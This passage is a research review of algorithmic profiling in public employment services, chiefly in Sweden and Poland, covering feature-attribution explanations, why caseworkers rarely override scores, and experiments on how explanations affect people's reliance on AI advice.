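Berman and colleagues studied the first version of the Swedish tool, which was in use until April 2023. They interviewed 15 managers, strategists and caseworkers in 2021 and read the agency's internal documents. They asked for access to the model, a neural network trained on 1.1 million records, but the agency refused because it feared manipulation and cyberattacks. They assessed the tool on 14 questions drawn from common principles of trustworthy AI, such as performance, explainability, fair treatment and human oversight, and answered none of them with an unqualified yes.

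The agency used LIME to give caseworkers a ranked list of ten factors with each recommendation. Jobseekers got the top four in a letter. The agency had programmed the list to always put the length of current unemployment first, yet this input affected only the cutoffs, not the network's forecast. For someone who had been out of work for years, a few more months hardly affected the result, so the first factor on the list may have mattered less than those below it.

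The list did not mention the cutoffs, which the agency adjusted to suit its budget and its target number of participants, so caseworkers could not tell from it when a moved cutoff had changed someone's category. Berman and colleagues point out that marking everyone as needing support would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the tool. Most jobseekers did not find work within six months, but the agency had limited places, so it had to use the tool to turn away many people who would have needed help by this measure. Caseworkers could not have learned this from the ten factors.

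The list also didn't show whether each factor raised or lowered the forecast. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of how the agency words its decisions, gives the example of a 45-year-old who has been unemployed for a year and whom the tool places at a moderate distance from the labour market. Both facts may have pointed to a moderate distance, or one may have raised the forecast and the other lowered it. A reader can easily assume the wrong explanation and believe they have understood. Other readers know they haven't understood, such as a caseworker in an earlier evaluation, quoted by Berman and colleagues, who said that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale".

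Berman and colleagues say the explanations were not faithful. That claim is stronger than their evidence, because they inferred it from LIME's known weaknesses and could not test the Swedish lists. In their summary they call the matter unclear, which seems right. Their complaints about the fixed first place, the missing directions and the hidden cutoffs are better supported, since they rest on how the agency designed the list.

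Most of these faults look fixable. Berman and colleagues draft a better explanation for an imaginary model that scores a person's need for support from 0 to 10. In their example, a jobseeker scores 4, and the programme is open to people who score between 3 and 7. Good local conditions took away 3 points, a long history of unemployment added 5, and looking for part-time work added 2. A caseworker could check each of these facts and see how far the person's score is from either limit.

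They also suggest letting people ask the tool what-if questions, such as how moving to Stockholm would affect the score. This would be easy to build, and a caseworker could use it to test whether a doubtful entry changes the score. But the answer would describe how the model behaves, not what would happen if the person moved. If the score rises when the municipality is changed to Stockholm, that is because jobseekers registered there found work more often, and they may differ from the shop assistant in ways that moving would not change.

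A more drastic remedy is to replace the neural network with a model simple enough to read. Denmark's employment service used a decision tree with five variables. If a jobseeker was not confident of finding work, the tree gave an 83% risk of continued unemployment, regardless of the other four variables. The Swedish agency had tried two simpler models, which were 66% and 74% accurate, against 68% for the network. The comparison is loose, because the simpler models forecast how long unemployment would last and the network forecast the chance of a job within six months. Still, it doesn't suggest that the agency needed an unreadable model to get an accurate one. Amarasinghe and colleagues are more cautious about simple models in general, since it can take a lot of work to reduce messy administrative records to a few meaningful inputs.

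### What the model does not know

A caseworker who understood the model perfectly would still not know what it had missed. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) consider an ideal reader who has the model's inputs and prediction and knows how these relate to real outcomes. They prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and prediction cannot improve this reader's decisions, because it only repackages information the reader already has. This is true even if the reader also knows things about the case that the model does not.

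Caseworkers are not ideal readers, since a person with half an hour per jobseeker will not weigh 26 inputs correctly. Explanations may therefore still be useful to them, but the proof shows that any benefit must come from helping them make better use of the inputs or of what they know themselves.

A caseworker's main advantage over the model is their own knowledge of the case. A list of the model's inputs doesn't include that knowledge, so the caseworker has to notice what is missing. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how novices discuss such systems, used the fictional case of Harald, a 49-year-old waiter with a bad knee. His profile says that he worked less than 75% of the past four years and has no care obligations. Both entries are correct, but the profile omits that he had been looking after his mother, that this has now ended, and that he is keen to work. The system gives him a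 chance of less than 25% and puts him in the lowest group.

An attribution for Harald's score would presumably put his work history near the top. It could not mention his mother, because the model has no data about her. But a caseworker who sees the work history there has a reason to ask about it, and then his mother comes up. The best reply to the objection about missing information is that an explanation doesn't have to contain the missing fact if it leads the caseworker to the right question. It can also lead the caseworker to question bad data, by drawing attention to the entries that most affect the score.

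The reply is sound, but it supports less than it seems to, because much of the benefit would come from simply showing the caseworker the inputs and their recorded values. If the ranking is roughly faithful, it also helps the caseworker decide where to look first, which is of some use when there are 26 inputs and little time.

A short list of factors also does not show why a factor is missing. If Harald's knee is not among the ten factors listed, the model may have no health data, or it may use that data but give it little weight. A caseworker who assumes the model has no health data and overrides the score because of the knee may count the knee twice. To rule this out, the caseworker needs a complete list of the model's inputs, which belongs in a general account of the model.

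Some evidence suggests that an explanation can help for reasons that have little to do with its content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over judging without an explanation, while highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. Perhaps the highlights made people read more carefully, which would help them use the text in front of them. But a caseworker can't find Harald's mother by reading his profile more carefully.

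Other researchers have tried to choose what to show based on what the reader already knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, built a version of SHAP that highlights information people's decisions have not yet taken into account, and it reduced people's errors more than ordinary SHAP did. However, *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that when readers draw conclusions from why an item was selected, the best way to choose items becomes more complex and may confuse readers who take the list at face value.

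All of this assumes that caseworkers have useful information that the model lacks. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three forecasts of whether 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany would find work within about six months. A statistical model explained 8.4% of the variation in outcomes. Adding the caseworkers' forecasts raised this to 10.2%, adding the jobseekers' own forecasts instead raised it to 13.0%, and using all three raised it to 14.0%. So caseworkers had some extra information, but jobseekers had more. When van den Berg and colleagues turned the combination into a yes-or-no rule, the caseworker's forecast never changed the answer.

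Evidence from Sweden and Denmark also suggests that a caseworker's general impression of a jobseeker is weak grounds for an override, and that what the jobseeker says is often better. Berman and colleagues report that the Swedish agency once added caseworkers' ratings of motivation, social skills and work skills to a simple model, and its forecasts did not improve. In Denmark, the jobseeker's own guess about how long unemployment would last was the most predictive input. These findings are averages over routine judgments, and they reveal little about the rare decisive fact, such as a signed contract.

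In the Swedish meeting, the caseworker hears the jobseeker's own forecast after the model has run. The caseworker can't tell from a list of the model's factors how much weight that forecast deserves.

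## Why caseworkers follow scores

A caseworker who notices a wrong score may still let it stand. The second premise of the argument that explanations enable oversight is that caseworkers are willing and free to depart from the score. If they are not, a better explanation changes little. Caseworkers can follow a score for at least five reasons, and an agency's records look much the same for all of them. A low override rate is therefore not proof of automation bias, though people often treat it as such.

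| Reason for agreeing | What is going on | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The caseworker gives the score too much weight, or stops looking for other evidence | People miss contrary evidence that they would notice without the score, even when overriding is easy and safe |
| Justified reliance | The score forecasts better than the caseworker can | Caseworkers do worse when they rely on their own judgement |
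| Selective adherence | The score fits what the caseworker already thought | Agreement depends on the view the caseworker held beforehand |
| Protection from blame | A mistake made with the system brings less trouble than one made against it | Overrides increase when both mistakes have the same consequences |
| Costly departures | Rules or workload make an override slow or laborious | Overrides increase when forms get shorter or meetings get longer |

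Accepting a wrong score does not prove automation bias. Someone who follows a score that is right three times in four, and cannot tell when it is wrong, will repeat all its mistakes but may still do better than they would alone. To show bias, researchers must show that people had better evidence available and would have done better by using it.

A caseworker who fears blame or has no time may follow a score while quite sure that it is wrong. This also technically fits the definition of automation bias, since the caseworker follows an output that the available information contradicts. But the caseworker has not misjudged anything, so a remedy that improves judgement will not help. The term is more useful if it is kept for people who misjudge the evidence or never look at it.

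### Poland's three profiles

Poland profiled its jobseekers from 2014 to 2019, and its caseworkers hardly ever overrode the result. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs the system from internal ministry documents and interviews with people who helped develop it and the law behind it. The ministry began work on the system in 2012, when registered unemployment had reached 13.4%. Money for support was very short, and in 2011 fewer than 13 in every 100 registered jobseekers had received a place in a programme. The ministry changed the rules on who could apply rather than securing more funding.

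Profiling took the form of a questionnaire with 24 questions. The software answered eight of them from the register, using facts such as age, gender and education. The caseworker put the other sixteen to the jobseeker and chose from a list of preset answers. The software gave the answers between 0 and 8 points, with more points for answers that supposedly made a person harder to employ. It added the points into two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", multiplied them by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries. The jobseeker then fell into one of three profiles:

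- Profile I was for people who needed little help. They could use job placement and, where a caseworker saw good reason, some other services.
- Profile II gave access to the widest range of support, including training and subsidised jobs, if there was money for it.
- Profile III shut people out of all the regular programmes. They could join special programmes or outsourced services, but job centres rarely offered any.

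According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of jobseekers were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Those in profile III had almost no access to support and could not appeal against their profile.

The Polish score was not a risk score in the sense used so far, because nobody had estimated how likely each person was to find work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the developers tried versions of the formula on pilot data until it put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect the profiles of hundreds of thousands of people. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) adds that the data about jobseekers were unreliable and that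 the developers had misapplied the psychometric model behind the formula.

This nearly rules out justified reliance, at least in hindsight. If the system does not forecast, a caseworker has no reason to defer to it as a better forecaster. At the time, though, a caseworker who believed the ministry could have relied on the profile in good faith, because the ministry presented profiling as objective and kept the formula secret until a court ruled in 2016 that it was public information.

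### What the 99.4% shows

Polish caseworkers had the final say and could change any profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports ministry figures showing that caseworkers did so in 0.58% of cases. *Time to Question if We Should* (Delobelle, Scott and colleagues) cites a matching acceptance rate of 99.4% as evidence that the system ran almost automatically, even when caseworkers knew that a profile was wrong.

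The figure comes from early in the system's use. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a less precise one, with corrections "below 4 per cent", so acceptance may later have been a few points lower. It was still very high compared with Sweden, where caseworkers overrode about 13.5% of recommendations, or Catalonia, where they changed 20% of group assignments. The rates would probably not differ so much between countries if caseworkers agreed mainly because people generally tend to trust machines.

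According to the same ministry figures, 49.3% of caseworkers had changed a profile at least once. The average caseworker was responsible for 234 jobseekers in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two people. So about half the caseworkers knew how to override a profile and had seen reason to, but they did it very rarely.

Caseworkers had practical reasons to change few profiles. To change one, a caseworker had to type a justification, and the software recorded the change where the ministry could inspect it. A warning highlighted in green reminded caseworkers of this. Accepting a profile required no justification. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports that caseworkers mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

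Caseworkers had very little time. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, and in 2015 more than two thirds took no longer than four minutes. A four-minute interview with sixteen questions leaves 15 seconds for each question and its answer. In one short-staffed office, caseworkers processed 60 to 70 people a day. Interviews often took place in shared rooms, where jobseekers may have been unwilling to talk about an illness or a debt. At this speed the questionnaire was probably often a formality, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that caseworkers never asked jobseekers some of the questions.

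Overriding a profile also offered little benefit. Moving someone from profile III to profile II let that person apply for programmes, but most programmes had far fewer places than applicants, and caseworkers still chose among those who qualified. A caseworker who was sure a profile was wrong could reasonably doubt that correcting it would get the jobseeker a place.

Some caseworkers changed the result without overriding it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how caseworkers profiled homeless jobseekers, even though homelessness was not among the 22 preset answers to the question about what made it difficult to take up work. Some ticked the closest answer, such as "too much competition" if they thought employers would object to the lack of an address. Others asked further questions until the jobseeker mentioned a problem that was on the list, such as poor health. Still others made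 sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score.

Conditional answers left similar room for interpretation. A jobseeker might be willing to commute for three hours a day if the pay were good enough, and the caseworker had to decide within seconds whether that counted as willing. The ministry advised staff to hide the preset answers from jobseekers, so the jobseeker could not see which box the caseworker had ticked or object to it.

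If a caseworker ticks the answers that lead to the profile she wants and then accepts the profile, the records show agreement. The 99.4% therefore includes an unknown number of cases in which the caseworker determined the profile. The same acceptance rate could result from any of the three ways of using the system that HIIG's article describes. Many caseworkers treated the computer's result as final, others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker hoped for.

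Quiet adjustment gave caseworkers in Poland some freedom to depart from the score, so the second premise did not fail completely there. But it is a poor substitute for overriding, because the agency cannot learn from corrections it does not know about, and the false answers remain in the person's file. The adjustment can also work against the jobseeker, as it did when caseworkers steered homeless people into profile III.

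Selective adherence probably played a part too. Staff told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance and did not want a job. The questionnaire reflected a similar suspicion. It included a question about the main reason for registering, and an interest in health insurance counted as a sign of lower employability. The profile would therefore often confirm the view of a caseworker who already held it. Profile III also meant less work for caseworkers. One called it a big plus that she hardly had to look after these people, which left her more time for those she could help.

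The clearest sign that acceptance did not mean trust comes from the government's own evaluation. According to AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The answers came from job centres rather than individual caseworkers, and more than half of the centres did not call profiling useless. Still, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. The paper attributes both the reluctance and the hidden workarounds to policy and to the way offices were run.

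The 99.4% figure shows that the formal override was not filtering out errors. Even if every change was justified, caseworkers used it to correct fewer than 6 profiles in 1,000. Far more than that must have been wrong by any sensible standard of need, because the formula did not measure anyone's chances and the answers omitted common problems. But the figure does not show why caseworkers let the errors through. The best-supported explanation is that departing from the score was burdensome, followed closely by fear of blame. Automation bias may also have contributed. The records can't rule it out, because they would not show that a caseworker had rushed through an interview and never considered whether the profile fit.

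In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues more generally from the Polish data that research has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected how policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also influence oversight. Her case is persuasive for Poland, but a few researchers who often work together produced most of the evidence, and the evidence comes from interviews and official statistics, not from trials that varied the workload or the form.

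Poland's government abolished profiling in 2019 after a court ruling on a procedural fault, not because caseworkers had failed to correct the system. The Supreme Audit Office had found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. It found that the scoring treated women differently from men, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have listed the data for profiling in a statute instead of leaving this to a minister. The government could have repaired the fault by moving the list into the statute, without changing the caseworkers' position.

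### How a recommendation shields the decision-maker

Fear of blame can change a caseworker's decisions even when she judges the evidence perfectly. Without a recommendation, she alone is responsible for her mistakes. When there is a recommendation, she can share the responsibility for a mistake by following it, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she is solely responsible and has also gone against advice.

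Suppose a caseworker counts a wrong decision as a loss of 1, whether she accepted the profile or overrode it. If nothing else is at stake, she should override whenever she thinks the profile is more likely wrong than right. Suppose also that a mistaken override brings a reprimand, which she counts as a further loss of 3, while nobody reprimands her for accepting a mistaken profile. If q is her estimate of the probability that the profile is wrong, her expected loss is q if she accepts and 4(1 − q) if she overrides. Overriding is better only if q is above 0.8. If she counts the time and trouble of writing a justification for the override as a further loss of 0.5, q has to be above 0.9. If she counts it as a loss of 1, she gains nothing by overriding even when she is certain the profile is wrong.

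In this calculation, an explanation can change only q. An unusually informative explanation might raise q from 0.4 to 0.7. That would be enough for a caseworker with nothing to fear to override the profile, but one who expects a reprimand would still accept it. In signal detection terms, fear of blame raises the threshold for overriding but doesn't make the caseworker worse at telling wrong scores from correct ones.

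Bail decisions in Kentucky suggest that protection from blame can matter in practice. In a 2023 study, Albright compared cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient. Judges risk public blame if someone they release commits another crime, and Albright interprets the result to mean that the recommendation protected them. If that is right, judges did not need to believe that the algorithm knew better, as long as other people would accept it as an excuse.

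In Kentucky, this protection from blame seems to have made judges bolder, because the recommendation supported the decision that carried the visible risk. In a job centre, it is more likely to make caseworkers passive. Few people will notice if a jobseeker wrongly put in profile III stays unemployed for another year, because the profile led them to expect it, whereas an override is recorded with the caseworker's name and reasons.

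McLaughlin and Spiess (2025) describe a similar problem in a mathematical model. The decision-makers in the model treat the recommendation as the default and are reluctant to deviate from it, so they follow it more often than the evidence warrants. One remedy McLaughlin and Spiess consider is to withhold the recommendation in some cases. Without a recommendation, a caseworker cannot use it to deflect blame or get into trouble for ignoring it. But she also loses any information it carried, so the remedy makes most sense where the recommendation would add little to what she already knows.

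### How strong is automation bias?

Experiments can measure how far people still defer to a machine without paperwork, supervisors or a busy schedule. The two large experiments described below, one with online workers and one with professionals in hiring and banking, provide evidence about why people agree with a machine, but they did not test the effect of explanations.

The results vary a great deal with who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) lists nine studies of people using AI advice that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Two others gave experts a task outside their job. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias or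 none.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier research came from participants who had no reason to check the advice. That would be good news for employment services, whose caseworkers are experts doing their own job. But the studies in the review also differed in subject and design, and the groups that found bias add up to ten studies, not the nine the review counts. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most of the studies that found automation bias involved predicting the future, which is harder than checking a fact about the present. Expertise helps caseworkers, but they also have to make predictions, the kind of task on which people rely most on a machine.

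The amount of information may also lead caseworkers to follow scores. Ziadeh and Knoche cite research in which tasks with twelve variables count as highly complex, and people depend more on AI advice as complexity rises. The Polish questionnaire had 24 items, and the 2022 Swedish model had 26 inputs.

A large randomised experiment gives a closer view of how people check suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a value that, they were told, an AI had extracted. In fact the researchers had chosen the values, so they knew exactly which were wrong. They randomly varied three things:

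- whether a participant who rejected a value had to enter the correct one,
- whether the first three values were all right or all wrong,
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. Participants who had to enter the correct value rejected fewer values than the others, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made participants less willing to reject values, with little effect on overall accuracy.

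Typing in one number is much less work than writing a justification that a ministry might inspect. If even typing a number is enough to reduce corrections, the Polish rules could plausibly have prevented a great many. Whether that does harm depends on which overrides caseworkers give up. If most of those overrides would have been mistaken, as Rambjer's estimate for Sweden suggests they can be, a burdensome form may even improve decisions.

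Neither the bonus nor the first three values made a noticeable difference. The bonus result counts somewhat against the idea that people defer to machines because they have no stake in the outcome, although £0.75 for one participant in ten is a weak incentive. The result for the first three values is odder, because people who rely on advice sensibly should become more suspicious after three errors in a row. These participants did not, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the errors.

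Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week before, those with a favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate overall than sceptics, who wrongly rejected more correct values. Recruiting sceptical caseworkers on this basis would be rash. Suspicion helped in this task because more than half of the values that counted were wrong, but it could do more harm than good with a score that is right three-quarters of the time.

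The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as an emission. Many participants probably did not understand those rules well enough to see a problem, so the 69% they missed is weak evidence of deference. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how many errors people missed because of the AI and how many they would have made anyway.

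### People who ignore good advice

The opposite fault also occurs. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

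A third of the professionals decided without a model. The others saw grades from one of two models, with an explanation of how each characteristic affected the grade. The "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" model left both out. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

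Most participants would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, whichever model they had. Yet when choosing between two applicants, they picked the recommended one only about 55% of the time (chance would give 50%), even when the model rated that applicant clearly higher. As a result, people with advice earned no more than people without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it does better.

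These professionals could depart from the advice by ticking a different box, without giving reasons or answering to a supervisor. They did nearly the opposite of what the Polish caseworkers did, which suggests that the 99.4% resulted more from the conditions in job centres than from a general habit of obeying computers. The comparison is rough, because choosing between two strangers in an experiment differs from assigning a profile to someone across the desk, and professionals who repeat a task for years may come to trust a tool in a way that doesn't show up in twelve choices.

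The advice had only a weak influence, but it still did harm. Participants without advice somewhat favoured women, those advised by the fair model favoured neither sex, and those advised by the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led people to favour Germans over Italians. Participants followed the generic model's advice as often as the fair model's, despite the warning. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's unit for policy experiments, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

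The experiment also tests selective adherence, because the researchers had asked participants beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Selective adherence was already a recognised rival to automation bias in public administration research, largely because of experiments in the Netherlands by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023). They found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned. This pattern did not appear among civil servants, but they may have been unusually careful because the test came shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped select parents for childcare benefit investigations.

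In the hiring and lending experiment, participants' own preferences affected their choices, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to suit those preferences. But the preferences had the same influence whether people had the fair model, the generic model or no advice. This is a milder result than selective adherence in the strict sense, which would require evidence that people give welcome advice more weight than unwelcome advice of the same quality. Anyone who gives some weight to their own view and some to the advice will agree more often with advice that matches their view, even if they treat all advice the same way.

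Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and would put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They wanted to know when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Caseworkers are in a similar position. If a caseworker never hears what happened to the jobseekers whose scores she changed, she cannot find out whether she should change more scores or fewer.

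### Which of these causes an explanation could cure

An explanation tells a caseworker more about a score, so it is most likely to help when she agrees with the score because she has missed something. Of the reasons caseworkers follow scores, automation bias best fits that description. A caseworker who has stopped looking for other evidence has a reason to start again if the explanation lists an outdated occupation. But the same list could also make a wrong score more convincing and deepen the bias. Only experiments that vary the explanation can show which effect is stronger.

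An agency could also try to reduce automation bias by asking caseworkers to record their own assessment before the software shows them its result. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, and that forming a view first can lead to more accurate decisions. The recorded assessments would also provide the data needed to detect selective adherence.

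Caseworkers can rely on a score when doing so is justified, but they have to know when it is. A general account of the system could help them judge this better than an explanation of each score. If the Polish ministry had told its staff that it had tuned the formula to produce groups of a certain size, they would have known that a profile was not a forecast and that they had little reason to think it reflected more knowledge than they had.

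Selective adherence is harder to correct. A caseworker who already believes that a jobseeker does not want to work will find support in a list that puts refused job offers first, even if the person had good reasons to refuse them. An explanation might help in one situation, when it shows that the score depends on the caseworker's own entries. Two thirds of the answers in the Polish questionnaire came from the caseworker. When she marked someone as unwilling to make an effort and the software then put that person in profile III, she might have taken the result as independent confirmation of an opinion she had just entered herself.

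An explanation can protect a caseworker who overrides a score from blame, or expose them to it. A caseworker who sees that the score rests on an outdated occupation can give that as the reason for the override, whereas Polish caseworkers who did not know the formula could not say where it had gone wrong. But a supervisor can use the same explanation to ask why the caseworker disregarded the ten factors on the screen. Which effect is stronger depends on how the agency chooses to treat mistaken overrides and whether it asks for reasons when a caseworker accepts a score.

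An explanation takes time to read and gives caseworkers no extra time. Spending 30 seconds on a list of factors uses an eighth of a four-minute interview. An explanation also does not remove a warning or create places on a training course. According to AlgorithmWatch, some jobseekers used the Polish scoring rules to game their results after the rules became public. Caseworkers who were already steering the answers could have used the rules in the same way, to get the profile they thought right without writing a justification. The ministry would have counted each of those cases as agreement with the computer.

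## Experiments on explanations and wrong advice

Caseworkers who are free to depart from scores still have to identify the wrong ones. The third premise is that an explanation makes them more likely to depart from a score when it is wrong than when it is right. An agency's own records are a poor test of this because nobody knows which scores are wrong when the decisions are made. In an experiment, researchers know which scores are wrong, and they can show an explanation to some participants and withhold it from others.

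### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them recognise wrong advice, so the obvious test of an explanation, whether people who get one make more correct decisions, can be misleading. Suppose that some advice is right 75% of the time, and that a caseworker rejects 30% of it at random. She accepts 70% of the correct advice and rejects 30% of the wrong advice, so 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of her decisions are right. An explanation then makes the advice sound more convincing, and she rejects only 20% of it, still at random. Now 65% of her decisions are right, but she is no better at recognising wrong advice, and she accepts 80% of it instead of 70%.

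If people become more likely to accept correct and wrong advice by the same amount δ, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1)δ, where p is the share of advice that is right. Such an increase raises accuracy whenever the advice is right more than half the time. A test of the third premise therefore needs to report the hit rate (the share of wrong advice people reject) and the false alarm rate (the share of correct advice they reject) separately.

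### Explanations that mostly raise agreement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant looked at 16 adverts, with photographs and specifications, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice that was right in 75% of cases, according to three car experts. Half the participants also saw a written explanation. Separately, half saw the model's verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict.

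Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points among people who also saw the two separate verdicts. Across both groups, people with explanations accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% for people without. They rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, 37.7% compared with 40.0%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

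Increased agreement alone would explain most of the gain. If explanations had made people 4.7 points more likely to accept any advice, correct or wrong, accuracy would have risen by about 2.4 points, compared with the actual rise of about 3. The rest might reflect slightly better judgement, since the rates imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.27 to 0.35, but the experiment could not distinguish this from no change. It also could not rule out a modest effect on error detection, because only a quarter of the cases contained wrong advice.

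Even the most accurate group, which got 66.9% of decisions right, would have done better by accepting all the advice. Across the experiment, participants rejected correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

More worryingly, participants treated agreement between the model's two partial verdicts as a sign that its advice was correct, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the adverts so that the model was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts agreed, participants who could see them rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who could not. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made no difference. A caseworker who sees ten factors that all point towards long unemployment may be similarly reassured, although all ten come from a single model.

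Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used a task much closer to risk scoring than judging a car's price is. They showed 320 people tables of personal details, such as age, education and marital status, and asked them to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from a language model that was right between 67% and 76% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

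People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The most persuasively worded explanations slowed people down and seem to have produced less agreement than the neutral ones, perhaps because they sounded too much like a sales pitch.

The unchanged accuracy is not strong evidence by itself. When advice is right 70% of the time, ten extra points of agreement would raise accuracy by only four, which is easy to miss. Marusich and colleagues' follow-up analysis, which looked at correct and wrong predictions separately, is more telling. Without an explanation, participants followed correct predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. Explanations narrowed that gap, because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs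 repeating. But participants followed more of the wrong predictions even though they learned after every case whether they had been right, which caseworkers seldom do.

In both experiments, the explanation was fluent text. An explanation that exposes the error more plainly might do better, and *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), describes an attempt to build one. 218 people read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and rated how well each applicant fitted the job from 0 to 100. Each CV came with an algorithm's rating, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

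Half the participants also saw a simple feature attribution, a bar chart of how much each of five qualifications had raised or lowered the rating. In the inaccurate cases the bars were wrong too, and anyone who compared them with the CV could see that the algorithm had made a mistake. One chart, for example, had a long negative bar for an applicant's final grade, although the CV gave a grade well above average.

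The charts had the opposite of their intended effect. They made little difference when the algorithm's rating was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, people who saw the chart stayed closer to the wrong rating than people who did not. Those who saw the chart also felt they understood the algorithm better. Perhaps participants who doubted a low rating saw which qualifications had supposedly lowered it and took that as a reason to stop doubting.

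This is direct evidence against the third premise, and it concerns the kind of explanation that employment services tend to use. Two weaknesses are that the "true" ratings were the average opinions of six graduate students and that all the errors went in the same direction. However, 88 of the participants had experience as recruiters, and Hunsicker and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the result.

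Showing people how confident a model is may help them more than explaining its answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten visual puzzles in which they had to work out a missing picture. The AI got six puzzles right and four wrong. Students who saw an explanation written by a language model accepted 84.2% of the correct answers, but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones by finding the right answer themselves. Students who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer accepted 75.8% of the correct answers and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones.

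The difference in recovery looks large, but it was not statistically significant because each group had only 20 students. The two groups also got their advice from different models, so some of the wrong answers may have been easier to spot in one group. Accuracy was about the same in all the groups with AI help, whatever came with the answer.

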